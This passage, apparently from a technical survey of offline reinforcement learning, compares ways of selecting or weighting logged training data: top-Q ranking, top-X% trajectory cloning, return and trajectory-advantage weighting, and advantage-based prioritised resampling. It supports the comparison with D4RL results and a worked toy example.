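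Variety also matters for states that the optimal policy never visits, because an imperfect policy may end up in them and need to recover. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025), in *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation*, analyse this with two kinds of error. Let $\epsilon$ be how far the learned policy's action probabilities differ from an expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Let $\epsilon_\mu$ be the probability that the policy, once it is in a state the expert never visits, is still in such a state one step later. For episodes of $T$ steps and rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$, they derive

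$$|J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi)| \;\le\; (\epsilon_\mu T + 3)\,\epsilon\, T R_{\max}.$$

The result assumes, roughly, that the learned policy visits the expert's states no more often than the expert does. With 1,000 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, lowering $\epsilon_\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the limit on the loss from 503 to 203 times the largest reward. Better recovery helps more when $\epsilon$ is larger, as it usually is for a policy trained on few examples, but the formula then shows only the direction of the effect. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ it gives limits of 5,030 and 2,030, which both exceed the largest possible loss of 2,000.

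Their experiments support this. They used an optimisation procedure to compress D4RL logs into 256 synthetic examples, then cloned policies from those examples. On HalfCheetah, cloning the full medium-expert log gave a better policy than cloning the full medium-replay log, with scores of 53.1 and 45.1. After compression the order reversed, with 22.0 for medium-expert and 35.9 for the more varied medium-replay log. Walker2d showed the same reversal, while on Hopper the two logs performed similarly after compression.

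These benefits of variety don't extend to H. No action from A leads there, so a policy never needs to recover from it.

### Selection favours overestimates

A learned Q-function also contains errors, and taking the highest estimates selects for errors that happen to be positive. Suppose all transitions have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The average error among the top fraction $p$ is

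$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid \varepsilon > z_p] = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_p$ is the threshold that an error exceeds with probability $p$. For the top tenth, $z_p$ is 1.28 and the density there is 0.1755, so the selected transitions look 1.75 too good on average. The bias grows as the budget shrinks, to 2.67 for the top 1% and 3.37 for the top 0.1%.

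When true values differ as well, noise weakens the ranking without making it worthless. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth by estimated value looks 2.48 better than average but is actually 1.24 better. Selecting by true value would give a gain of 1.75. In general, a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the apparent gain is real, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true values and $\tau$ the spread of errors.

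A neural network that overvalues one state tends to overvalue similar ones, so the overestimates at the top of a ranking may come from a few regions of the state space, which would make the subset even more repetitive. The maximum in each backup also biases Q-values upwards before any data is selected. Nagarajan and colleagues compared predicted with achieved returns for DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, and found overestimation in all 57 Atari games they tested, even though the agents learned online.

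### What an unknown behaviour policy adds

If the behaviour policy is known, an analyst can predict which estimates are likely to be poor. Suppose a state appears 1,000 times in the log and the policy takes one action there with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01. The log should contain the common action about 990 times and the rare one about 10 times, and the error in the rare action's average outcome will be about ten times as large as the error in the common action's.

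Without the behaviour policy's probabilities, the analyst has to infer from the log where data are sparse. With continuous states, this means fitting a model of the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Q-Function Regularization* (Shi, Dadashi and colleagues, 2023) describes that policy as hard to estimate reliably. The model has the least data on rare actions, where its probabilities matter most for judging the Q-values.

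Selection bias is worse when the Q-function's errors are larger in some parts of the data than in others. Suppose every transition in a log has the same true value, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the 90% of the log where data are dense and 2 in the 10% where they are sparse. The sparse 10% then supplies 36% of the transitions ranked in the top tenth and virtually all of those in the top 1%. An analyst who can't tell which transitions come from the sparse part will see only that their scores are very high.

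Disagreement between separately trained Q-networks can substitute for the missing information. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures uncertainty as half the absolute difference between two networks' estimates and subtracts a multiple of it from their mean. It uses the result to choose safer actions during training. The same measure could flag suspicious scores in a ranking, but two networks trained on the same log can make the same error.

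One can also estimate the behaviour policy's Q-function, $Q^{\beta}$, as the Bellman–Wasserstein distance does. Shi and colleagues argue that this is easier than estimating the policy's probabilities, since training never needs the value of an unlogged action. On 15 D4RL locomotion logs, the distribution of their estimates largely overlapped with that of the returns that followed the logged actions. Random actions seldom scored much higher than the best logged ones.

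That is some evidence against overestimation, but matching distributions don't show that individual transitions are in the right order. Even the correct order would not solve the problem. In the example, $Q^{\beta}$ gives A-right a lower value, 4.05, because the collectors stopped at B half the time. H-go stays at 12 and C-go at 10, so the top 40 are the same.

Learning the behaviour policy would not be enough to compute the visitation ratio either. It helps describe where the data came from, but the analyst would still need to know which states the optimal policy would visit.

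### A comparison on nine locomotion logs

In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) tested top-Q selection on the medium-replay, medium and medium-expert logs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On each log, they trained Cal-QL, an offline value-based algorithm related to CQL, to get a strong policy and a Q-function. They then replaced every logged action with the policy's action in that state, chose 1,024 of the relabelled examples and trained a new policy on them by behavioural cloning.

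A budget of 1,024 transitions is about 0.05% to 0.5% of a log. The researchers repeated each subset until it matched the original log in size, so that every clone received the same amount of training. They averaged the normalised scores over five random seeds.

Besides random choice, top reward and top Q-value, the comparison included three methods developed for choosing training data in supervised learning. Herding picks examples whose average features are close to those of the whole dataset. GraNd picks examples that produce large gradients early in training. GradMatch picks a subset whose combined gradient resembles that of the full data.

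| Log | Random | Top reward | Top Q | Herding | GraNd | GradMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 28.0 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 26.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 10.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 32.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 29.3 |
| Hopper medium | 50.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 14.5 | 18.3 |
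| Hopper medium-expert | 32.7 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 43.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 47.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 23.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 41.9 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 32.2 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 44.5 |
| Average of the nine | 33.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 22.5 |

Top-Q selection scored lower than random choice on every log, and its average score was about a sixth as high. The paper reports an average of 27.0 for random choice and 40.8 for its own method, Stepwise Dual Ranking, which combines Q-values with the rarity of states and the time step. The better figures are the averages of the nine individual scores, 33.5 and 39.7. They put Stepwise Dual Ranking about 6 points ahead of random choice instead of nearly 14, and make the failure of top-Q selection even clearer.

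Every candidate example is relabelled with an action from the same strong policy, so the methods differ only in which states they select. Poor labels can't explain the low scores, because a clone trained on the whole relabelled Hopper medium-replay log scored 93.0 in the 2025 paper, against 6.1 here for the top 1,024 examples. If the top-Q method scored the relabelled actions, as Stepwise Dual Ranking does, it ranked states only by their value.

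The small example behaves in the same way. After relabelling, all 30 transitions from A go right and all six from B go on to C, but the top 40 still come from H and C. A clone trained on those 40 has an average discounted return of 2.9 if it chooses at random wherever it has no example. A random 40 includes at least one example from each of A and B about 96% of the time, and a clone trained on it has an average return of 7.9, close to the optimum of 8.1. Random choice does well partly because relabelling has already corrected the actions. Without relabelling, a random subset would mostly teach the clone to go left at A.

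Choosing transitions by logged reward, which contains no value-estimation error, did about as badly as choosing them by Q-value, so selection bias is unlikely to be the main explanation. Lei, Cheng and Tao think that a single criterion probably overlooks other factors such as diversity. Their random subsets fit this explanation, since those from the varied medium-replay logs scored higher than those from medium-expert logs on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. But these comparisons don't measure how much each cause contributes.

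A smaller test in the 2025 paper also suggests that the top of the ranking is repetitive. With 256 examples from the six medium and medium-expert logs, top-Q selection averaged 5.4 and top-reward selection 2.4, while random choice averaged 17.5 from the relabelled data and 7.7 from the log with its original actions. With 1,024 examples from the same six logs, random choice from the relabelled data averaged 32.2 but top-Q selection only 6.4, so the extra examples hardly helped top-Q selection. This comparison is rough because the two papers trained their clones differently.

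The results for the three borrowed methods show that replacing the Q-value with a general measure of usefulness isn't enough. Herding came last although it is designed to represent the whole dataset, perhaps because a subset can match the dataset's average without covering the states that a policy passes through. GradMatch did worse than random choice on average but beat it by 9 to 12 points on all three medium-expert logs. All three methods used the default settings of a data-selection library, so tuning might improve them.

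### A better Q-function removes only one of the causes

A more accurate Q-function would reduce the selection bias and help the learner choose between actions. But it wouldn't fix the ranking as a whole, because exact Q-values produce the same useless top 40 in the example.

Pessimistic estimates can make the ranking worse. Suppose again that the learner's backups subtract $b/\sqrt{n}$ for a pair seen $n$ times. At $b = 5.5$ the learner still finds the optimal policy, because it values going right at A at 0.42 and going left at −0.33. But X-go now has a value of 0.88, since the log contains 24 examples of it, and all 24 rank above A-right. The first A-right transition therefore drops to 68th, from 44th with exact values. The penalty keeps the learner from trusting rare data, but it also lowers the rank of rare transitions, which are the most important ones to keep here.

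Improvements to the network's design have a similar limit. Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer that raises or lowers all the action values in a state together. For example, if the layer's inputs for two actions are 3 and 1, it can add twice their average to both, giving 7 and 5. The difference between the actions is still 2, but the network can learn the part of the value they share faster. In DQN, the layer reduced overestimation in all 57 games and, in most of them, increased the gap between the best two actions relative to the size of the values. But the shared part depends only on the state, even when it is more accurate, so ranking transitions from different states by their Q-values still mostly ranks the states.

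There is also evidence that something other than value estimates often limits offline learning. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ran 15,488 experiments that varied the value-learning method, the way of deriving a policy from the values, and the amount of data used for each step. The way of deriving the policy often affected performance more than the value-learning method did. The main exception was a maze task with sparse rewards and long episodes.

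They then let offline policies continue learning online in six D4RL tasks, and measured how far the policies' actions differed from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the errors on states from the original log hardly changed. The errors shrank on states that the policies themselves visited, and the errors there predicted performance best. In another test, the researchers added varying amounts of noise to the actions of the experts who collected the data. Performance generally improved as the noise widened coverage, even though the logged actions became worse.

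Park and colleagues advise people who collect data to prioritize coverage over optimal actions, particularly around the states that the optimal policy is likely to visit. They didn't test rules for discarding logged data, so their work supports this view of data selection only indirectly. Still, their results suggest that discarding states to concentrate on high-value transitions loses coverage that a better Q-function would not replace.

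### Where Q-ranking works

Q-values are suited to comparing actions in the same state. In the example, keeping only the transitions with the highest-valued action in each state removes the 24 A-left and 3 B-stop transitions. The remaining 73 include all 12 on the optimal path, and a clone trained on them follows that path.

Reweighting can use the same comparison without deleting any state. With weights proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, each A-right transition counts about 545 times as much as an A-left transition. The log contains four times as many A-left transitions, but a tabular clone still goes right at A with probability 0.993. H-go has a far larger weight than either, which doesn't affect the tabular clone's choice at A because it learns each state separately. In a neural network with limited capacity, the large weights on H could reduce accuracy at A.

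Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how effective comparisons within a state can be. They train a clone on all the data without ranking it. At run time, the clone proposes several actions for the current state, and a separately trained Q-function picks one. In Cube-Double, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves two cubes, a single action from the clone led to success in 7.2% of trials. Picking at random from 32 proposals gave 6.7%, so extra proposals alone did not help. With a Q-function trained by IQL, success changed as follows.

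| Number of proposed actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% |
| 8 | 69.3% |
| 16 | 68.8% |
| 32 | 62.4% |

The clone already proposed good actions some of the time, and the Q-function could be used to pick them out. The decline after four proposals is consistent with the selection bias. If all the actions were equally good and their Q-values had independent normal errors, the largest error would average 1.03 standard deviations among four proposals and 2.07 among 32. Lin and colleagues give a related explanation for the decline on another task, a puzzle. They suggest that more proposals include more actions outside the data, which the Q-function tends to overvalue. Sixteen proposals worked best on that task, so the best number depends on the task.

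This is harder to apply to a log when states are continuous, because each state usually appears only once, with one action. The analyst has to estimate the value of the other actions, as advantage-based filters do.

Ranking across states can also work if the optimal policy visits the transitions with high Q-values. Without the H transitions, the 12 highest-ranked transitions in the example are exactly the 12 on the optimal path, but keeping only the top six, which all come from B and C, leaves the clone with no examples at A. The cut-off has to be below the lowest Q-value on the optimal path, which belongs to the first step when the only reward comes at the end. In the full log, at least 44 transitions must be kept to include any example of A-right, and 49 to include all six.

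Lei, Cheng and Tao rely on a weaker form of the same link in Stepwise Dual Ranking. They use the Q-value as a rough stand-in for how often the optimal policy visits a state, on the grounds that a good policy tends to seek out valuable states. Their method compares Q-values only among states from the same time step, and it also requires the states it selects to be rare in the log.

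## Filtering by trajectory return and by advantage

Instead of ranking transitions by their Q-values, an analyst can rank whole episodes by their returns, which can be computed from the log without a learned Q-function. The analyst can also rank transitions by advantage, which compares each action's value with the average for its state, so a valuable state no longer raises the rank of every action in it.

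### Keeping the best episodes

*Top-X% cloning* ranks the trajectories by return, keeps the top X per cent and trains a policy to imitate them. Unlike filtering by Q-value, this keeps the early steps of a good episode as well as its rewarding end.

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) moved all the reward in nine D4RL locomotion logs to the last step of each episode. This leaves every return unchanged but makes it harder to tell which actions earned the reward. Cloning the top 10% of episodes by return gave an average normalised score of 78.2, compared with 38.7 for cloning everything and 40.8 for CQL. Decision Transformer, which trains on all the episodes and also takes the return as an input, scored 75.4. Filtering helped most on mixed logs, raising the clone's average from 14.6 to 69.4 on the medium-replay logs.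 On Hopper's medium log, which a single policy collected, filtering lowered the score from 64.4 to 61.1.

Omori and colleagues also used logs of partly trained policies controlling a simulated robot arm, where each episode either succeeded or failed. Only 244 of 1,500 episodes succeeded at lifting a cube, and 716 of 3,900 at moving a can to its container. Cloning only the successes raised the success rate from 46% to 94% on the cube task and from 45% to 84% on the can task. Each figure is the best result at any point in training, so the results are somewhat optimistic for every method.

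In the example log, the top 10% is seven of the 67 episodes, and all seven start at H. To include all three episodes that go from A through C, we have to keep the top 40, or 60% of the log. A clone trained on those 40 follows the optimal path, but an analyst who didn't already know that path would have no reason to choose 60%.

Subtracting the average return for the starting state corrects the order. The average discounted return is 12 from H and (24 × 1.8 + 3 × 8.1 + 3 × 0)/30 = 2.25 from A.

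| Episode | Number | Discounted return | Average from its start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-right, B-go, C-go | 3 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 5.85 |
| H-go | 37 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A-left, X-go | 24 | 1.8 | 2.25 | −0.45 |
| A-right, B-stop | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |

The top seven now include all three good episodes and four from H, which is enough for a tabular clone to follow the optimal path. The difference in the last column is the *trajectory advantage*.

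### Anchoring

Poor episodes harm a behaviour-cloned policy because it copies them. Hong and colleagues argue that these episodes also limit the performance of most other offline learners, because these learners stay close to the behaviour policy to avoid errors from unseen actions. They call this *anchoring*.

A common version of the constraint subtracts $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy from the learner's objective. The best policy under this penalty is a standard result, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a paper on training a robot-control model, state as

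$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(A^{\beta}(s,a)/\alpha\right),$$

where $A^{\beta}$ is the advantage under the behaviour policy. At A in the example, that policy's Q-values are 4.05 for going right and 1.8 for going left. With $\alpha = 3$, the learned policy goes right with probability 0.35. If the collectors had chosen the two actions equally often, the same Q-values and the same penalty would give 0.68. The learner knows in both cases that right is better, but the frequencies in the log pull it to the left.

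*Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect with continuous actions. In its example, the agent makes a single decision, and the logged actions form four equally large clusters, centred on (±0.5, ±0.5), with different average rewards. TD3+BC settled on (0.2, 0.2), which lies between the average of the clusters and the best one, in a region with few logged actions. It found the best cluster after the researchers repeatedly gave more weight to the better actions. On a mixture of random and expert data for Walker2d, TD3+BC scored 25.6 with uniform sampling and 110.0 with sampling in proportion to return.

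### Deriving the episode weights

A learner can sample good episodes more often without deleting the others. Let episode $i$ have weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and let $\mu_i$ be the policy that produced it. Hong and colleagues observe that weighted sampling is equivalent to learning from a different behaviour policy $\mu_w$, whose expected return is

$$J(\mu_w) = \sum_i w_i\,J(\mu_i).$$

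The log contains one return $G_i$ from each episode, not $J(\mu_i)$. But if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, repeating an episode's actions produces the same return. One can therefore treat $\mu_i$ as the policy that repeats those actions and replace $J(\mu_i)$ with $G_i$.

Putting all the weight on the best episode would maximise the sum, but the learner would then have only one trajectory. Hong and colleagues add an entropy term that favours spreading the weight:

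$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i G_i \;-\; \alpha\sum_i w_i\log w_i .$$

At the maximum, $G_i - \alpha(\log w_i + 1)$ has the same value for every episode, so $w_i$ is proportional to $\exp(G_i/\alpha)$. This is *return weighting*, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls its strength. A value near zero concentrates the weight on the best episode, and a very large value gives uniform sampling. When episodes start in different states, *trajectory-advantage weighting* subtracts from $G_i$ the return predicted from the starting state. Hong and colleagues fit this prediction by linear regression.

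They rescale returns to run from 0 to 1 and use temperatures of 0.1 or 0.2. With a temperature of 0.1 in the example, return weighting draws 99% of the sampled transitions from H and only 0.9% from the three good episodes, or about two transitions in a batch of 256. Trajectory-advantage weighting raises the good episodes' share to 94%. A tabular clone goes right at A with probability 0.96 under either scheme, because subtracting 2.25 from the return of every episode that starts at A doesn't change their relative weights. A neural network would benefit more from the change, since far fewer of its updates would use transitions from H.

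Strong weights also reduce how much data affects the result. A standard measure of the effective number of episodes is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 67 under uniform sampling and 3.9 under trajectory-advantage weighting here. With so few effective episodes, chance features of the three good episodes would strongly influence what a network learns.

### How lucky outcomes mislead

In a random environment, a high return may come from good luck rather than good choices. Hong and colleagues give an example with one decision. A safe action always pays 0.6, and a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose a log has 50 examples of each, and an analyst keeps only the episodes with returns above 0.8. About 25 winning gambles remain. Their average return is 1, but a clone trained on them always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. A clone trained on the whole log would earn 0.55 on average.

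Return weighting has the same fault. With a temperature of 0.1, the clone gambles with probability 0.96. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because the winning gambles still receive most of the weight. Subtracting the start state's average return doesn't help either, because both actions are taken from that state.

Methods that use the return as an input to the policy, as Decision Transformer does, can also mistake good luck for good actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) introduced three stochastic benchmark tasks because earlier tests had mostly used deterministic or nearly deterministic ones, including D4RL's continuous control tasks. One proposed fix is to group similar trajectories and use each group's average return. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that the groups themselves can still reflect chance events that the policy can't reproduce. *How to Provably Improve Return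 Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) uses a fitted model to set the target return in stochastic environments, because the best return in the log may overstate what a policy can reliably achieve.

Hong and colleagues tested their weights in three small control tasks where the simulator replaced 10% of actions with random ones. CQL with either weighting still did better than CQL with uniform sampling. This noise affects every episode in much the same way and partly averages out over many steps, so the test is milder than one in which the outcomes of certain actions depend heavily on chance.

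### Tests on 62 datasets

Hong and colleagues ran their main experiments on 62 datasets. They built 32 by mixing random data with expert or medium-level data, which made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the mixture. The other 30 were ordinary D4RL logs. Return weighting and trajectory-advantage weighting each improved behavioural cloning over uniform sampling on 58 of the 62 datasets, while keeping the top 10% improved it on 39. The table gives cloning scores for two robots on mixtures of expert and random data.

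| Robot | Expert share | Uniform | Top 10% | Return weighting | Trajectory-advantage weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1% | 4 | 3 | 16 | 17 |
| Hopper | 5% | 4 | 5 | 87 | 97 |
| Hopper | 10% | 5 | 6 | 105 | 103 |
| Hopper | 50% | 4 | 86 | 110 | 110 |
| HalfCheetah | 1% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 2 | 77 | 76 | 68 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 80 | 40 | 92 | 92 |

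With 10% expert data, the top-10% filter worked on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper, probably because of episode length. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so if 10% of the transitions are expert, 10% of the episodes are too. A random Hopper policy soon falls over, so its episodes are short. If 10% of the Hopper transitions are expert, far fewer than 10% of the episodes are, and the top 10% of episodes are mostly random behaviour. The fraction to keep therefore depends on how many good episodes the log has, which the analyst can judge from a plot of the returns.

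On ordinary logs, keeping only the top 10% of trajectories by return worked nearly as well as weighting them. Summed over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion logs, cloning scored about 447 with uniform sampling, 620 with the top 10%, 640 with return weighting and 644 with trajectory-advantage weighting. Over all 30 ordinary logs, the value-based learners performed about as well with weighting as without it, and their large gains came from the artificial mixtures.

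Later work casts doubt on some of the results for value-based learners. Yue and colleagues judged the paper's reported results unreliable because its scores for plain IQL were much lower than those in the original IQL paper. They instead used figures from the project's code repository and filled gaps with their own runs. On the six AntMaze tasks in D4RL, in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal, IQL scored 366.7 out of 600 with uniform sampling, 281.9 with trajectory-advantage weighting and 154.8 with return weighting. Training IQL on only the top 10% gave 0 on every task.

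The weights were less harmful on nine locomotion logs, where trajectory-advantage weighting lowered IQL's total slightly, from 682.7 to 677.8, and raised TD3+BC's from 669.7 to 708.7. Hong and colleagues had repeated their experiments with the official IQL code and reported gains similar to their original ones, so the two groups disagree about IQL. The cloning results look more secure, because Yue and colleagues' total of 477 for uniform cloning on the nine locomotion logs is close to the earlier 447.

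### The cost to stitching

A trajectory filter treats each episode as entirely good or bad. This works when the log contains complete examples of good behaviour, but it can remove the parts of episodes that a value-based learner would join together.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) show the contrast clearly in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran behaviour cloning on the top 2%, 5% and 10% of trajectories in each dataset and reported the best of the three results.

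| Log | Top-X% cloning | IQL | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 110.9 | 101.5 | 111.0 |
| AntMaze, small maze | 62.8 | 85.5 | 99.5 |
| AntMaze, medium maze, "play" data | 5.4 | 72.2 | 93.0 |
| AntMaze, large maze, "play" data | 0.0 | 39.6 | 60.3 |

Half of Hopper's medium-expert log comes from an expert, so the top few per cent of episodes show how to do the whole task. In AntMaze's large maze, a learner has to combine sections of different routes, and good complete episodes also seem to be very rare. Returns there are either 0 or 1, and Hong and colleagues report a positive-sided variance of 0.0045 for one version of the log, which fits a success rate of about 0.5%. (It also fits 93%, but their plain clone scored 0.) At 0.5%, three-quarters of the top 2% of episodes would be failures, and filtering by return cannot separate better failures from worse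 ones because they all have a return of 0.

The same thing would happen in the example log if its three good episodes broke off at B and resumed there as new episodes. Q-learning could still stitch them together, but all six episodes that go right from A would have a return of 0, while those that go left would still have 1.8. The average return from A would fall to 1.44, so the trajectory advantage would be −1.44 for going right and 0.36 for going left. Dropping the worst 10% of the 70 episodes by either measure would remove every example of going right from A.

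Hong and colleagues list as a limitation that their weights require complete trajectories from the start of the task. An analyst should therefore check for time limits, missing segments and resumed episodes before computing returns.

### A filter with the average as its threshold

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*, applied an episode filter to BEAR (which keeps its policy within the range of logged actions), IQL and TD3+BC, none of which simply clones the data. They mixed random, medium and expert data for four simulated robots. They scored each episode either by its mean reward per step or by the discounted sum of remaining rewards, averaged over the episode's steps, and kept the episodes that scored above average. Runs with and without the filter made the same number of passes through their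 data, so the filtered runs used fewer updates. The table shows average returns, not normalised scores.

| Learner | Data | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | all | 3,855 | 657 | 177 | 1,755 |
| BEAR | mean-reward filter | 3,506 | 5,576 | 234 | 3,106 |
| BEAR | discounted filter | 2,898 | 7,845 | 109 | 3,355 |
| IQL | all | 4,591 | 7,473 | 2,217 | 4,164 |
| IQL | mean-reward filter | 4,695 | 10,155 | 2,101 | 4,278 |
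| IQL | discounted filter | 4,480 | 10,540 | 2,297 | 4,705 |
| TD3+BC | all | 1,767 | 8,769 | 2,649 | 401 |
| TD3+BC | mean-reward filter | 1,616 | 10,566 | 2,937 | 1,355 |
| TD3+BC | discounted filter | 1,244 | 10,874 | 2,767 | 3,934 |

Filtering helped in 17 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but only one of six on Ant. Chen and colleagues describe their filter as consistently better on three of the four robots, but on Hopper it lowered the return in two of six comparisons. The table has no error bars, so differences of a few per cent mean little. The large gains are more convincing, and they fit the anchoring argument because the filter removed many poor episodes and the learners did much better on some tasks. The results for Ant show that filtering can also remove useful data.

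Which episodes the filter keeps also depends on how they are scored. In the example, the mean reward per step is 12 for an episode from H but 3.3 for a good episode from A, because two of its three steps have no reward. The average over all episodes is 7.1, so the filter would keep only those from H. Dividing by length is therefore risky when the reward comes at the end of a task. If rewards are instead discounted from the start of each episode, the good episodes from A score 8.1 against an average of 7.6, and the filter would narrowly keep them.

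### Weighting transitions by advantage

An advantage can pick out good steps from a poor episode. *Advantage-weighted cloning* trains a policy on every transition but gives more weight to actions that are better than the average for their state:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i \exp\!\left(A(s_i,a_i)/\alpha\right)\,\log\pi(a_i|s_i).$$

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places several methods in the same family, including AWR, AWAC, IQL's policy step and top-10% cloning. All of them train the policy to copy logged actions with unequal weights. Top-10% cloning gives every step in an episode the same weight, either 1 or 0.

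When the data is weighted by the behaviour policy's advantages with a temperature of 1, the clone in the example goes right at A with probability 0.70, and at B it almost always goes on to C. Its average discounted return is 6.2, compared with 2.25 for an unweighted clone. The probability of going right is lower than with weights from the optimal Q-function, because the behaviour policy's Q-function undervalues that action.

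An example from Yue and colleagues shows how filtering by advantage permits stitching. The agent chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ in each of two states. One trajectory takes $a_1$ in both states, earning 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The other takes $a_2$ in both, earning 0 and then 1. Both return 1, so weighting trajectories by return gives them equal weight. Without discounting, the average return is 1 from the first state onward and 0.5 from the second. Each rewarded action therefore has an advantage of 0.5, and each unrewarded action has an advantage of −0.5. Keeping only the actions with positive advantage joins the first step of the first trajectory to the second step of the other, for a return of 2.

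The advantages have to come from somewhere. According to *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the original AWR compared observed returns with a fitted state value, while later methods learned a Q-function, which makes better use of data from other policies. A cheaper estimate uses only state values and the observed next state:

$$A(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

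According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), a similar estimate is biased in random environments because it credits the action for whichever state the agent happened to reach. In the gambling example, the state is worth 0.55 on average, so a winning gamble gets an estimated advantage of 0.45 and the safe action gets 0.05. The safe action's estimate is correct, but the gamble's true advantage is −0.05. A Q-function that averages wins and losses would rank the safe action higher.

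### Offline prioritised resampling

Yue and colleagues use this estimate to choose how often each transition enters training. Their method, *offline prioritised resampling*, first fits the value of the behaviour policy and computes the advantage of every logged transition. It then samples transitions with probability proportional to

$$\omega_i = A_i - \min_j A_j .$$

The lowest-ranked transition gets a weight of zero, and better ones get more.

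Weighting the data by any non-negative function that increases with the exact advantage gives a behaviour policy at least as good as the old one. Within each state, the old policy's average advantage is zero by definition. The weighting moves probability from actions with lower advantages to actions with higher ones, which can't lower that average. Because the average is then at least zero in every state the new policy visits, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's.

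The improvement from one round may be small. In the example, the clone's probability of going right at A rises from 0.20 to only 0.28. At B it no longer chooses *stop*, and the clone's average discounted return rises from 2.25 to 3.56. Yue and colleagues usually repeat the calculation three to five times, each time estimating advantages for the reweighted data, and then widen the spread of the weights. Without this last step, most weights stay close to 1 and have little effect.

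On the nine locomotion logs, the method raised the total score of behavioural cloning from 476.8 to 683.6, with the first round reaching 651.0. A simpler version, which weights each transition in proportion to its episode's return, reached 542.2. TD3+BC rose from 667.7 to 734.1, CQL from 681.0 to 714.1 and IQL from 682.1 to 727.8. Three random logs, where one poor policy had collected everything, contained little good behaviour to select, and the return-based version barely changed TD3+BC's total on them, from 19.1 to 19.6.

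The value-based learners needed two samplers, a prioritised one for training the policy and a uniform one for training the Q-function. When Yue and colleagues used prioritised data for both, CQL's total on the locomotion logs fell to 652.8, below its score without prioritisation. On AntMaze, IQL's total fell from 392.2 to 145.0, and it scored 0 on four of the six mazes. They suspect that prioritisation widens the mismatch between the training data and the policy under evaluation, which can make Bellman backups unstable.

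The method also works without complete trajectories. With half the transitions in each locomotion log randomly deleted, it still raised TD3+BC's total from 647.2 to 712.7. Random errors in the advantages also had little effect. Adding noise as large as the advantages' normal variation lowered the total on the full logs from 734.1 to 733.2. That noise was independent for each transition, so it could average out among similar states, whereas an error that consistently overestimates the advantages of gambles would not.

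### Better actions in the same states

Advantage weighting improves the choice of action but leaves the states in their old proportions. The exact difference between a new policy and the behaviour policy is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\beta) = \sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[A^{\beta}(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the *new* policy determines which states occur. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* gives the objective that AWR uses as an approximation, in which the states come from the behaviour policy instead.

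The two can differ substantially. In the example, going right at A has an advantage of 1.8 and going on at B has one of 4.5. The optimal policy always reaches B one step after A, so its improvement is 1.8 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.85. The collectors reached B in only a fifth of the episodes from A, so the objective gives the decision at B a fifth of the weight it has under the optimal policy, and the improvement appears to be 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.61.

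A strict filter has the same limitation. Keeping only the best logged action in each state leaves 73 transitions, but 61 of them are at H and X, which the optimal policy never visits. B-go and C-go each make up 4% of the retained data but a third of the optimal policy's steps, so the concentrability coefficient falls only from 11.1 to 8.1. With a budget of 12 transitions, a random sample from the 73 would include about two from the optimal path.

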